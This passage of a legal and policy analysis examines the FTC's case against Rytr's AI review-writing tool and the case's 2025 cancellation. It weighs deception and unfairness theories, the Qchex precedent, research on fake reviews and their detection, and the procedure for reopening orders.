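A better objection was that the FTC had not identified a single Rytr draft that anyone had posted, whereas Regina's prices had appeared in newspapers and Winsted's labels had misled shoppers. Rytr's critics could cite Regina in reply. The Third Circuit wrote there that it is enough if deception is possible, and that the public interest lies in stopping deception "at its incipiency", though it was ruling on advertisements that had already been published.

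### Was the review tool inherently deceptive?

The FTC wrote that it is "plainly wrong" to call a product inherently deceptive when it has a legitimate use that benefits consumers. It found such a use in the complaint's own description of the tool, which could produce a first draft for the user to edit.

That test is more lenient toward toolmakers than the one in the punchboard cases, where the court considered the boards' primary and usual use. Since their other use was awarding cash prizes by lot, the court did not have to decide how much honest use would have protected the manufacturers from liability. Ferguson's 2024 test was also a little stricter than the FTC's later one. He accepted that Section 5 prohibits products with no reasonable use except to help someone violate it, so a far-fetched honest use might not protect a toolmaker.

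Ferguson conceded that he "might agree" with the decision to file the complaint if the tool really had no or almost no legitimate use. Much of his disagreement with the majority was therefore about fact, and neither side had much evidence. He dismissed the majority's allegation as a bare assertion. The honest use seemed obvious to him, since many people find reviews hard to write and could start from a draft and remove whatever was inaccurate. Consumer Reports replied that an honest customer would have to delete most of the invented details and add real ones, and questioned why anyone would then want the draft. After reading the same complaint as the FTC's commissioners, it was unsure whether users could even edit a draft on Rytr's own site.

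Truth in Advertising went further and argued that fabricating reviews is "the very reason for which" the tool "is being bought and sold". That cannot be true of every subscriber, because each subscription included 42 other functions. Ferguson is probably right that some people used the tool honestly. A customer who writes poorly in English might type in three true details and correct the result.

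The share of Rytr's use that was honest depends on whether one counts users or drafts. Suppose that 50,000 ordinary customers each drafted two honest reviews. The 630 heavy users generated at least 381,600 drafts, so those 100,000 honest reviews would make up at most about a fifth of the total, even though about 99 per cent of users were honest. Nobody knows the real figures. A random sample of inputs and drafts from Rytr's records would have done much to settle the dispute, but the FTC published only four examples.

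### What did Rytr know?

A supplier can be liable for knowing supply even if its product is ordinary. Under the FTC's wording, the supplier needs only reason to know of the customer's plans, not actual knowledge. Lawyers call this constructive knowledge, which means that a reasonable person would have recognized those plans from the available facts, even if no one at the company did.

The FTC acknowledged that the complaint came closest to meeting this standard when it cited Rytr's usage records. But the complaint did not allege that Rytr had actual or constructive knowledge that customers were using the reviews to violate Section 5. Consumer Reports argued that Rytr did know, because Rytr's own records showed the bulk use.

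Those records certainly suggest fake reviews, but they don't show that anyone at Rytr had looked at the records. Waltham's officers had received complaints, and Singer's wife testified that she had mailed the officers proposed advertisements. The FTC had no comparable evidence against Rytr. However, in 2025 it objected partly to how the earlier commissioners had written the complaint. A future Commission could allege constructive knowledge outright, find some of the drafts on review sites, and bring nearly the same case without contradicting the set-aside order.

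Ferguson was less consistent about the standard in his dissent. He first wrote that a supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it "knows, or has reason to know" what the customer will do. He later said the government must show that a defendant "knew that he was participating" in someone else's violation. The authorities he cited also vary. The Shell majority required reason to expect deception, a 2016 appeals court decision on affiliate marketing required actual knowledge and either participation or control, and criminal aiding and abetting requires specific intent. Ferguson said he was not trying to define every case in which a supplier could be liable. In the set-aside order, which he voted for as chairman, the FTC settled on "has reason to know", the same standard it had proposed in early 2024 for suppliers under its Impersonation Rule.

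Consumer Reports also argued for the lower standard, but it misquoted the Shell statement, in which Pitofsky and colleagues wrote "reason to expect", not "reason to know". More importantly, the passage describes a company that passes on a false representation, so both Ferguson and Consumer Reports stretched it by applying it to a toolmaker.

Ferguson's claim that courts had required knowledge in similar cases "for decades" is also too strong. In Waltham, his main example, the court did not make knowledge part of its general rule, and Regina and Helbros suggest that intent is not required. Even so, a knowledge requirement is sensible for products that are themselves harmless. Regina and Helbros could check their own prices, but a software company cannot know what every customer will do with a document. The requirement does create a legal risk for the FTC, because the more knowing supply resembles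 aiding and abetting, the more strongly a defendant can invoke Swindle's doubt that Section 5 covers aiders and abettors.

### The First Amendment

Ferguson also objected that the First Amendment limits the government's power to regulate the inputs of speech, citing Supreme Court decisions against a tax on paper and ink and against limits on political spending. He argued that if the FTC could ban Rytr's tool, which helps people write, it could also ban Microsoft Word because someone may use it to create a fake review, or Adobe Photoshop because someone had used it to fake a celebrity endorsement.

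Consumer Reports answered that companies have no constitutional right to deceive, and that the FTC had acted because the most obvious use of the tool was illegal. Regina had tried a similar defence in 1963, claiming a right to give its opinion of what its products were worth. The court replied that nobody has a constitutional right to distribute fictitious list prices.

This answer works well for a false price, but less well for a tool that can also help people write honest reviews. Regina could still issue accurate list prices, but the ban on Rytr also covered tools for writing honest reviews. The constitutional problem was therefore more serious for the 2024 order's ban than for the complaint's accusation. A court could have found Rytr liable and still required the FTC to write a narrower order.

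### Four hard cases

**A punchboard.** Punchboard makers lost repeatedly in court, so any sound test of liability should cover them. But a blank board could be used for a game at a children's party, and under the FTC's test a product with a legitimate use is not inherently deceptive. The FTC could still hold the manufacturer liable for knowing supply, since a firm that sells half a million dollars' worth of boards a year for use in shops has every reason to know how the shops use them. The 2024 majority would have reached the same result more directly, by asking whether the boards had any significant honest use.

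Neither side would hold the maker of a word processor liable merely because some customers write fake reviews with it. But if the company learns from a court judgment that one subscriber runs a fake-review business and renews the subscription anyway, it has reason to know that the customer will use the service to violate Section 5. The FTC did not exempt general-purpose products from this kind of liability, so the companies on Ferguson's list are safe only while they have no reason to know what a particular customer is doing. Under a test like the one in *Cox*, having reason to know would not make them liable.

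Capping a review tool's output, as Consumer Reports wanted, at five reviews a month for example, would make bulk fraud impractical but would not make the drafts more accurate. A restaurant owner might need only five reviews from invented diners, which would look like normal use in the seller's records. The seller would probably be safe under the 2025 order, because the tool has an honest use and the seller would have no reason to know about the fraud from its records. It would be less safe under the 2024 theory, since the FTC had objected to how little input Rytr's tool needed as well as how much it produced. A tool that asked customers what had happened and added nothing to their answers would prevent deception better than a cap, because any lies would come from the user.

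Suppose someone at the company checks the usage records and finds that one account has generated 83,000 reviews of moving services. The account might have an innocent purpose, such as research on software that detects fake reviews, which requires a lot of fake reviews. But the company could ask, and if it got no good answer, it would have reason to know what the drafts were for. If it kept serving the account, its position would be much like Waltham's. Under Ferguson's stricter closing standard, it could still argue that it had only suspected fraud.

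If the government has to prove that a company actually knew about its users' deception, the company has a good reason not to look at its records of how customers use its product. A "reason to know" standard weakens that incentive. The FTC found the allegations about Rytr's records insufficient, but it did not explain how suspicious records must be before a company has to act, or whether a company must monitor its customers' use at all.

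Liability for knowingly supplying the means of deception would also have suited a narrower remedy. The court in Regina approved an order that barred the company from supplying list prices only when it "knows or has reason to know" that they are too high. A similar order would have let Rytr keep its review tool but required it to cut off customers who were evidently faking reviews. The FTC's 2024 majority banned the tool instead, and in 2025 Ferguson and Meador cancelled the entire order.

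## When offering a tool is an unfair practice

In Count II of its complaint, the FTC accused Rytr of an unfair practice. A company can commit one without making a false statement or knowing that anyone has come to harm, so the disputes over Rytr's knowledge mattered less here than in Count I. Instead, the FTC had to satisfy a three-part test in the FTC Act, 15 U.S.C. § 45(n). A practice is unfair only if:

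1. it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers,
2. consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves, and
3. benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

The FTC set out these requirements in a letter to two senators in 1980, and Congress later wrote them into the statute. An unfairness charge fails if any one of them is not met. In the set-aside order, the FTC concluded that the complaint did not meet the requirements on injury and benefits, and it did not discuss whether consumers could have avoided the injury.

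### Was injury likely?

In the complaint, *In the Matter of Rytr LLC*, the FTC alleged that Rytr's tool was likely to fill the market with fake reviews. Shoppers who relied on them would waste money on products they would not otherwise have bought. Honest businesses would lose sales to those that cheated, which could leave consumers with less choice and lower quality.

Holyoak answered that the FTC had not shown that any draft was false or that anyone had posted one. She said it had assumed that subscribers pasted drafts into review sites without correcting them. She thought this implausible because Rytr offered up to three versions of each draft, and a user who meant to post drafts unread would not need to compare them. "Unfairness requires proof—not speculation—of harm," she wrote. The FTC agreed in the set-aside order, finding that the complaint did not adequately allege any likely injury,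 let alone a substantial one.

The three versions are weak evidence of honest use, since they would be just as useful to someone who wanted three fake reviews. Consumer Reports argued more basically that the FTC did not need evidence of a posted review, because Section 5 covers practices that are likely to cause injury. It was right, although the phrase it quoted, "reasonably foreseeable injury", comes from a clause on foreign commerce in the U.S. Code (2018). The general test separately covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury.

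Without a posted review, the FTC could not show that Rytr had already caused injury, but it could still try to show that injury was likely. Holyoak treated the lack of proof of past injury as if it also ruled out likely injury. She supported her remark about speculation by citing the FTC's statement in the 1980 letter that it was not concerned with "trivial or merely speculative harms". A footnote to that sentence adds that an injury may be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people" or raises "a significant risk of concrete harm". Fake reviews fit both descriptions fairly well.

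For a Rytr draft to injure a shopper, a subscriber had to post it with false details left in, the review site had to let it through, and the shopper had to believe it. The FTC had no direct evidence of any of these steps. But there were so many drafts that they could have injured shoppers even if only a few passed all three steps. The heaviest users generated at least 381,600, and if they posted one in a hundred, shoppers would have faced about 3,800 fake reviews.

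The set-aside order also concerned what the FTC had alleged, not what it could have proved. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a complaint normally accepts the alleged facts and draws reasonable inferences from them. If someone generates thousands of reviews for a business that shares a name with their email address, it is reasonable to infer that they plan to post some. By that standard, it is hard to accept that the complaint alleged no likely injury. Holyoak's objection would have been much stronger at a trial, where the FTC would have had to prove that subscribers posted the drafts or probably would.

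### Qchex and the question of who caused the harm

Holyoak also argued that Rytr's tool was neutral and that any harm would come from the people who misused it. Consumer Reports cited a case in which a court rejected a similar defence from a company that made cheques.

From 2000 to 2006, Neovi ran Qchex.com, a website where anyone could create a cheque. Users signed up with a name, an email address and a password, then entered the details of a bank account, a payee and an amount. Qchex turned this into a valid cheque that needed no signature. It either emailed the cheque to the payee, who could print it with special ink and paper, or had workers at a related company print and post it.

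Bank account details are easy to obtain, and for most of those six years Qchex did not check whether users controlled the accounts they entered. Fraudsters therefore drew cheques on other people's accounts. Judge McKeown (2010) wrote for the Ninth Circuit in *FTC v. Neovi, Inc* that Qchex had frozen over 13,750 accounts for fraud. Those accounts had produced nearly 155,000 cheques worth more than $402 million, which was over half the value of all cheques drawn through the site. The victims included Goldman Sachs, the University of Chicago and the FTC itself. In one case, a man arranged for a woman he had met online to receive a $4,000 cheque and asked her to wire $3,000 of it to a friend in Nigeria. The cheque was worthless, and she bore the loss.

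To reduce fraud, Qchex began in 2005 to deposit three to twenty cents in a new user's bank account and ask the user to report the amount. But this test did not apply to emailed cheques or existing users, and a user who passed it for one account could then draw on others. The test ended in April 2006, when the company that processed the deposits cancelled its contract.

In court, Qchex argued that it did not create cheques, because nothing happened until a user typed something in. McKeown replied that by this logic a publishing house does not create books, since authors supply the words. Users could not have made the cheques without Qchex's software, so Qchex's argument implied that nobody had made them.

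The court held Qchex liable for its own conduct in creating and delivering cheques without verifying them. The FTC did not have to prove that Qchex actually knew of the harm. It was enough that the company's practices had contributed to other people's schemes and that injury was a "predictable consequence". McKeown wrote that Qchex had done more than aid others, so she took no position on whether the FTC can pursue those who aid and abet a violation, the question that had cast doubt on Count I. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wells*, the same court applied her test to defendants who had processed unauthorised withdrawals from consumers' bank accounts, and upheld an order for $1,779,700 in restitution.

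| | Qchex | Rytr |
|---|---|---|
| Input from the user | Bank details, payee and amount | As little as four words |
| Output | A valid cheque | A draft review |
| Delivery | By Qchex, through email or post | By the user, if at all |
| Complaints | Hundreds of letters and thousands of calls | None alleged |
| Measured fraud | More than $402 million in cheques from frozen accounts | None |
| Remedy | No cheques without verification, and $535,358 in revenue surrendered | No review service of any kind, and no payment |

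McKeown's answer to the claim that users did everything applies well to Rytr. Rytr arguably contributed more to a review than Qchex did to a cheque, because a Qchex user at least chose the payee and the amount. But Qchex also sent the cheques to the people who would lose money on them, whereas a Rytr draft reached no one until a user posted it.

The evidence against Qchex was also far stronger. Its president testified that the company had expected fraud from the beginning, and the court could estimate roughly how much of the business was fraudulent. In Rytr, the FTC could not identify a victim or a loss. The Qchex decision therefore supports treating the offer of a tool as a possible unfair practice, but it gives little support for finding unfairness without evidence of how people used the tool.

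The FTC did not mention Qchex in the set-aside order, and the order could not overrule it. Qchex still binds federal trial courts in California, where many AI companies have their headquarters.

### Could consumers have protected themselves?

The FTC alleged that consumers would find it "difficult or impossible" to tell Rytr's drafts from real reviews. Holyoak did not dispute this. Consumer Reports agreed with the FTC and added that sellers' fake negative reviews of their competitors make bad purchases even harder to avoid.

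In the 1980 letter, the FTC conceded that consumers can in some sense avoid almost any injury, for example by hiring experts to test every product before buying it. An injury still counts as unavoidable if such precautions are too expensive to be practical. McKeown reasoned similarly about harm that consumers could partly undo. Qchex had argued that victims could get their money back from their banks, but she accepted the trial court's finding that recovering it took time, trouble and money, and that victims could not use the funds in the meantime. A shopper who returns a bad vacuum cleaner is in a similar position, and a family that hires a bad moving company cannot return anything.

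Fake reviews harm even shoppers who respond by ignoring all reviews, because those shoppers lose the information in the honest ones. This weakens the best counterargument, which is that people know some reviews are fake and can ignore them or check a professional product test instead.

### Benefits and the drafting-aid argument

Holyoak considered the failure to weigh benefits the most significant flaw in the unfairness count. The FTC had alleged that the review tool had no legitimate benefit to the public. She answered with several:

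- The tool saved time for people who wanted to write a review.
- Some of them might not have posted a review without help, so other shoppers and honest businesses gained from the extra reviews.
- A draft could remind users of things they had not thought to mention. Someone who read that a dog shampoo reduced shedding might realise that their own dog was shedding more, and write that instead.
- Unlimited output across more than 40 functions spared users from running into word limits.

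In the set-aside order, the FTC cited as a benefit what the previous majority had criticized in the complaint, that Rytr's service produced "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little user effort". The FTC added that consumers benefit from new tools in general, even though almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses.

Consumer Reports again argued that an honest user would have to delete most of what the tool had invented. Suppose a draft makes six claims about a product and two happen to be right. The user has to check all six, remove four and add what actually happened. For a short review, that could easily take longer than writing it from scratch.

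This reply is convincing for most users, though perhaps not for those who write poorly in English. Holyoak's point about memory is also reasonable, but a tool could remind an honest reviewer just as well by asking, "Did you notice any change in shedding?", without putting a false answer in the draft. Her point about word limits has a similar weakness, because Rytr could have capped reviews and left its other functions unlimited.

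The 2024 majority asserted that the tool had no benefits, and the 2025 majority identified some but did not weigh them against the likely harm. Since the FTC has to prove its case, the lack of evidence counts against the complaint. In Qchex, by contrast, the FTC submitted a declaration from a law professor, who explained that large banks offered the same service more cheaply and more securely. The company answered with a short declaration from one of its executives, which the trial court dismissed as self-serving.

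Consumer Reports also suggested a more precise way to weigh benefits against harm. It compared Rytr to companies that fail to protect customers' data from hackers, which the FTC has pursued in nearly a hundred cases since 2005. The FTC intervenes only when those companies fail to take affordable precautions that would have prevented a greater injury. On this view, the FTC should have weighed the benefits of offering the tool without safeguards, which were small. A limit of one or two reviews per product would have barely affected honest customers, because few of them need to review the same product twice.

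The 2024 order banned capped and uncapped review tools alike, which made the third part of the test harder for the FTC to meet. In its 1980 letter, the agency had promised to also weigh the burdens of a remedy, including weaker incentives to innovate, and a total ban imposes a greater burden than a cap. The court in Qchex approved a narrower order that let the company keep making cheques if it verified its customers' accounts.

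### Why ChatGPT might come out differently

Consumer Reports had shown that ChatGPT would also write fake restaurant reviews on request. ChatGPT and Rytr look much the same on the first two parts of the test, because a fake review from ChatGPT can mislead a diner just as badly and is just as hard to spot. Consumer Reports acknowledged this and said the two products differ on the third part.

Consumer Reports considered ChatGPT's many other uses, the burden of anticipating every abuse, and the risk that new restrictions could block uses nobody has thought of yet. Restricting Rytr's review tool put little else at risk. Consumer Reports still saw "a strong case" that ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, should take some measures against fake reviews, but said that how many it should take was a complex question.

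Whether offering a tool is unfair depends on which practice the FTC evaluates. The benefits of offering ChatGPT at all clearly outweigh the harm from fake reviews. But Consumer Reports had asked it for "ten fake five star reviews", and refusing that request would not have harmed honest users. If a user instead claims to have eaten at the restaurant and asks for help with one review, OpenAI cannot tell whether the claim is true, and a refusal would hurt real diners. The FTC could therefore find that offering a general tool is not unfair, but that failing to refuse the most blatant requests is.

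A cheat who lost access to Rytr's tool could also switch to ChatGPT, which complicates the case against Rytr. McKeown rejected this kind of defence in Qchex, holding that a company that causes injury is not excused because someone else would have caused it anyway. But the court found Qchex's benefits small partly because banks and PayPal offered similar services. If a court treated Rytr the same way, ChatGPT's availability would make Rytr's tool less valuable to honest users, while Rytr would remain just as responsible for the dishonest ones.

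### What fake reviews do to shoppers

The FTC cited no research in its complaint, but there is good evidence that fake reviews lead people to buy worse products. This evidence is relevant to the first part of the test.

The most direct evidence comes from *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 10,000 people in the UK to shop for headphones, dash-cams or cordless vacuum cleaners on a website resembling Amazon. Each participant chose among five products at the same price. Which?, the consumer organisation that funded the study, had rated one of the five a "Best Buy" and another a "Don't Buy", but participants did not see these ratings. They had a chance of winning the product they picked, which gave them a reason to choose carefully.

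The researchers randomly varied what people saw. Inflated star ratings raised the share who chose the "Don't Buy" product by 5.8 percentage points, an increase of 55 per cent. Fake written reviews added about 6 more points. Together, they raised the share from roughly one in ten to more than one in five. Clumsy fakes, in which the reviewer might admit to being paid, had similar effects.

To put a value on these mistakes, the researchers asked another 1,000 people with accurate information how much they would pay for each product. They estimated that the inflated stars and fake text together cost shoppers about 12 cents for every dollar spent. The text alone accounted for about 7 cents, the more relevant figure for a tool that writes reviews. These numbers come from an artificial shop in which one bad product had fake reviews and its four competitors had none, so the loss on a real website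 could be quite different.

Studies of real markets suggest the same. Consumer Reports cited a 2011 working paper by Michael Luca of Harvard Business School, which linked favourable Yelp reviews to a 5–9 per cent increase in restaurants' revenue. That helps explain why a restaurant owner might use fake reviews, but it does not isolate their effect.

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studied Amazon sellers who bought reviews through Facebook. It used a temporary change in Amazon's policy to show that manipulated ratings had a large effect on sales. It also tested whether fake reviews work like advertising, by helping good new products get noticed. After sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that most of the products were poor.

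Research also supports the complaint's claim about honest competitors. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) combines data on Amazon products whose sellers bought fake reviews with a survey asking shoppers how common they thought such reviews were, to model what people would have bought without them. According to UCLA Anderson Review's summary, *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, unit sales rose by an average of 27.2 per cent for sellers who bought reviews and fell by 4.4 per cent for honest ones. Honest sellers cut their prices in response, which helped consumers a little, but bad purchases cancelled out the gain.

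### Can anyone tell a fake from a real review?

Consumers' ability to avoid the injury depends partly on whether they can recognise a fake review. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) showed 288 UK adults 50 reviews of home and kitchen products, half of them real Amazon reviews and half generated by OpenAI's o1 model. Participants judged 50.8 per cent of the reviews correctly, about what guessing would achieve, and accepted 64 per cent of the fakes as real. Their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

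Shoppers would probably do worse, because the participants knew they were looking for fakes and shoppers usually aren't checking for them. But the researchers had made their fakes unusually hard to detect. They studied thousands of real reviews and told the model to vary its length, use slang and make about five mistakes in every ten reviews. Rytr's tool, given ten words of input, produced a much cruder review of a roofing company, written in the voice of a roofer. The experiment shows what a determined cheat could do in 2025, but it is weaker evidence about the drafts in the complaint.

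The research on Amazon suggests that reading reviews more carefully would not help shoppers much. Shoppers in the survey by Gandhi and colleagues thought they could identify fakes from the wording, but reading the reviews did not make them more accurate. Akesson and colleagues found that people who shopped online more often were more vulnerable. They also found that a warning at the top of the page, with tips for spotting fakes, reduced the loss to shoppers by 44 per cent. Some of the injury is therefore avoidable, but only if the website provides the warning, and more than half of the loss remained even then.

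Software has a mixed record at detecting fake reviews. Meng and colleagues gave the same 50 reviews to seven AI models, including o1 itself, and none got more than half right. The models labelled nearly every review as real and caught about 9 per cent of the fakes. They were general chatbots from early 2025, and newer models have overtaken them. The researchers did not test software built for detection.

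Dedicated detectors can do better, at least on longer text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labelled these essays as AI-written, but false alarms were much more common when essays labelled as a mixture of human and AI text were also counted. The study could not measure how many AI-written essays the detectors missed. An admissions essay also gives a detector far more text than a typical review, which is about 33 words long on the review site Trustpilot.

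Even a perfect AI detector would not reliably identify fake reviews, because an honest customer may use AI to describe a real meal, and someone paid to praise a restaurant they have never visited may write the review without it. Detectors are therefore more useful to review sites, which can combine them with purchase records and account histories, than to shoppers.

### How common are AI-written reviews?

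The FTC's claim that Rytr's tool was likely to cause substantial injury would be weaker if businesses rarely posted AI-written reviews, but nobody has a reliable figure for how often they do. Estimates for fake reviews of all kinds vary widely. Consumer Reports cited press reports of studies that put the share at 39 per cent and about 30 per cent, while Meng and colleagues cite a 2023 UK government study that found at least one in ten reviews on shopping platforms were fake. Amazon says it detected more than 250 million fake reviews in 2023, and Trustpilot says it removes about 6 per cent of reviews as fake. Both figures are the companies' own counts of what they caught, and neither shows how many of the fakes were written with AI.

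Even with a large sample of reviews, small detector errors can greatly distort the estimated share written by AI when that share is low. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of AI-written reviews and flags 3 per cent of all reviews on a website. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of human reviews, the true share of AI reviews is about 2.2 per cent. If it wrongly flags 2 per cent, the true share is about 1.1 per cent. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compares earlier studies of web pages and scientific peer reviews, several of which did not correct for missed AI text, wrongly flagged human text, or both.

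*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) studies 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024 without using detectors. It compares the week before and the week after each of ten dates on which OpenAI released a model or cut its prices. If businesses were using AI to write fake reviews, better or cheaper AI should lead to more of them. The researchers expected the change to appear mainly in unverified reviews, which Trustpilot has not linked to a confirmed purchase or experience, so they used verified reviews as a comparison group.

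After these dates, the share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points among unverified reviews relative to verified ones, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. New models drove the effect more than price cuts did. The researchers suggest that businesses were using AI more to attack competitors than to praise themselves, though they note that Trustpilot may be better at removing fake praise than fake criticism. If they are right, the injury differs from the one emphasised in the FTC's complaint, which was mostly about shoppers lured into buying bad products. Rytr's tool could have produced either kind of review, since it offered a "critical" tone.

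The evidence is only suggestive. The researchers expected AI-written reviews to resemble one another, but found no significant change in how similar the reviews were. Two of the ten dates involved models for real-time conversation, which seem unlikely to be used to write fake reviews. The researchers also say they cannot estimate how many reviews on the site were AI-written, because their method detects only the change around each date and Trustpilot had already removed the fakes it caught.

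None of these studies measures harm from Rytr. Akesson and colleagues adapted their fake reviews from ones they found on Amazon, and Gandhi and colleagues studied sellers who paid people to write them. Meng and colleagues used a different AI model with much more elaborate instructions, while Lerman and colleagues could not tell which individual reviews came from AI. To connect Rytr to a loss, someone would have to match the drafts in its records to reviews on public websites, then compare sales at the businesses that received those reviews with sales at similar businesses that had none.

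## How the FTC reopened the order and what it called an undue burden

A final FTC order stays in force until it expires or the FTC changes it, even if most commissioners come to think it was a mistake. To release Rytr from the order, Ferguson and Meador had to use a separate power to reopen the case, which required a reason the law recognises. They concluded that the order was against the public interest, partly because it "unduly burdens" AI innovation.

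### The power to reopen a final order

The FTC's power to change or cancel its orders comes from Section 5(b) of the FTC Act, in the U.S. Code's *Unfair methods of competition unlawful; prevention by Commission*. For the first sixty days after serving an order, while a company can normally still ask a court to review it, the FTC can do this with whatever notice it thinks proper. In Rytr's case, that period ended around mid-February 2025. Ferguson and Holyoak did not yet have a majority, because Trump did not fire Slaughter and Bedoya until March.

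After the sixty days, the FTC must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before it changes the order. It must also show that either changed conditions of fact or law or the public interest requires the change.

The FTC interprets the first ground strictly. In 1998 it barred Toys "R" Us, then the largest toy retailer in the US, from getting toy makers to withhold their products from discount clubs such as Costco. By 2014 Walmart had overtaken the chain and Target had caught up with it, so the FTC deleted the parts of the order that depended on the chain's market power and kept others. In a blog post about the case, the FTC said that only real changes count, and that conditions already present when it issued an order do not justify modifying it. A change in the law can also be enough. The FTC loosened an order against the shoe company Nine West in 2008, after the Supreme Court overturned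 the rule on minimum resale prices that the original case was based on.

Nothing like this had happened to Rytr. The complaint had not changed between September 2024 and December 2025, and Ferguson and Holyoak had already pointed out most of its alleged flaws in their dissents. The FTC therefore relied on the public interest to reopen the order.

Congress did not define the public interest, and the FTC gives itself more freedom to reopen orders than it gives companies. A company that petitions for a change must support its request with sworn statements of specific facts. In a Federal Register notice (2000), the FTC called the company's burden "a heavy one" because the public benefits when orders are final. Businesses and consumers can then make decisions under fairly stable law. When the FTC acts on its own, it needs no greater public interest to reopen a case than it needed to bring it,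 according to a 1967 court decision that the FTC cited in the set-aside order. The benefits of final orders are the same whoever wants the change, but the FTC did not discuss them in Rytr.

The 2000 notice also lists examples of orders that the FTC had reopened in the public interest. One had imposed leasing requirements that could have delayed bringing rabies vaccine to market. Another had required a company to keep offering a licence that no one was likely to buy. Most of the examples concern orders that had become useless, harmful or clumsy, rather than orders that the FTC should never have issued. The closest to Rytr is an order against a hospital chain. A commissioner said in 1997 that a mistake of fact shared by both sides had justified reopening it.

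### How Rytr's consent shortened the process

The FTC's Rule 3.72(b), which LegalFix's *Reopening* reproduces, sets out what normally happens when the agency wants to change a final order on its own initiative:

1. The FTC serves the company with an "order to show cause", which states the proposed changes and the reasons for them.
2. The company has thirty days to answer. If it does not, the FTC may treat its silence as consent.
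3. If the company does not object, or objects without disputing any facts, the commissioners can decide the matter from the documents or ask for briefs and oral argument.
4. If there is a substantial dispute about facts, the commissioners order hearings, which an administrative law judge may conduct.

None of this happened in Rytr's case, because the company told the FTC that it agreed to the cancellation and waived its rights under the rule. The commissioners went straight to a final decision. They did not say in the set-aside order whether they or Rytr had first suggested the cancellation. The law firm Alston & Bird says Rytr consented after the FTC had finished its review.

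Rytr had good reason to agree, since the procedure mainly protects a company from changes it does not want, and this change would free Rytr from a twenty-year ban. The FTC had invited public comments on the original settlement for thirty days and had replied to eight commenters. If Rytr had petitioned to cancel the order, the public could have commented again and the FTC would have had to decide within 120 days, under a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). Because the FTC acted on its own initiative, it could cancel the order without hearing from anyone else, including Consumer Reports and Truth in Advertising, which had both supported the order. They might only have repeated their old arguments, but they might also have found some of Rytr's drafts on review sites, the evidence Ferguson had said was missing.

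Hardly anyone could have challenged the result in court. Section 5(b) gives a right of review to the company under the order, so Rytr had until about 20 February 2026 to ask a court of appeals to overturn the decision, but it had just accepted it. A consumer group or an honest competitor would have had to sue under general administrative law, show that the cancellation had injured it, and overcome courts' usual reluctance to make an agency enforce the law against someone.

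### What the White House asked for

The FTC said the Rytr order conflicted with two White House documents. The first is Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, President Trump set a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. He also told officials to review agency actions taken under President Biden's October 2023 AI order.

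The Rytr order did not clearly contravene anything in this document. The FTC had based the order on the FTC Act, so the review of actions under Biden's order did not obviously cover it. The document also does not contain the words "unduly burden." At most, a ban on one company's review-writing tool conflicted with the general policy of AI dominance, which is too broad to settle whether any particular order should stand.

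The AI Action Plan, included in AGORA's database of AI policy documents as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), is much more specific. A single bullet point under "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation" gives the FTC two tasks. The FTC should review investigations begun under the previous administration to make sure they do not "advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". It should also review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, from any administration, and "where appropriate" seek to modify or cancel those that "unduly burden AI innovation".

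The FTC should ask different questions when it investigates a company than when it reviews a final order. An investigation has not yet led to any restrictions, so the FTC has to consider how its legal theory would affect the industry if it succeeded. A final order has known terms and a known target, so the FTC can find out what burden it imposes. In Rytr, the FTC was reviewing a final order but spent most of its effort on the legal theory behind it.

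The White House did not explain how much burden is undue. It listed the review under "Recommended Policy Actions", although the FTC wrote that the Plan "requires" it. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted in a commentary on the Plan that presidents have not historically had direct control over the FTC. A more independent Commission could have treated the recommendation as optional.

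### The undue-burden argument

The FTC's reasoning in the set-aside order comes down to four steps:

1. The complaint did not plead a violation of Section 5.
2. An order that does not correct a violation gives consumers no benefit.
3. An order that restricts an AI product and gives consumers no benefit is an undue burden on AI innovation.
4. The public interest therefore requires the FTC to cancel the order.

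The first step depends on the FTC's analysis of deception and unfairness, which was stronger on what Rytr knew than on whether injury was likely. But even if the FTC was right about the complaint, the second step does not follow. The FTC first wrote that the facts in the complaint "do not support a finding" that Rytr had broken the law. In the next sentence, it treated the question as settled, writing that Rytr's services "did not violate Section 5".

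One of the FTC's main criticisms of the deception count was that the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, what its heaviest users were doing. That omission could justify dropping the count, but it leaves open whether Rytr did know. The FTC could have asked the company, but the set-aside order gives no sign that it did.

A better defence of the second step is that the FTC has authority to stop violations of the law, but no general authority to ban products it thinks are bad for people. If Rytr did nothing illegal, the ban was illegitimate even if it protected shoppers. This is a serious argument, but it is about legality and does not depend on a finding about innovation. It would apply equally to a company that sold printed review templates.

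### How large was the burden?

The FTC did not estimate what the order cost Rytr or anyone else. The only support in its one-paragraph discussion of the burden is a passage from Ferguson's 2024 dissent, which warned of "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle". By December 2025, the FTC had had fifteen months since the settlement became public to see whether this prediction was coming true, but it cited no developer who had dropped a product or investor who had pulled out. In the same document, it criticised the earlier majority for claiming, without "any empirical or even qualitative evidence", that the review tool was useless.

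The direct burden on Rytr looks small. The company had withdrawn the tool before the FTC announced the settlement, and the order did not restrict its other 42 functions. Rytr did have to keep records, file reports and accept the risk of large penalties if it brought the tool back. The ban could also have hurt its business despite the early withdrawal, because Rytr was already negotiating with the FTC and may have dropped the tool for that reason. It would have been simple to ask Rytr how many subscribers it had lost, or whether it wanted to offer the tool again.

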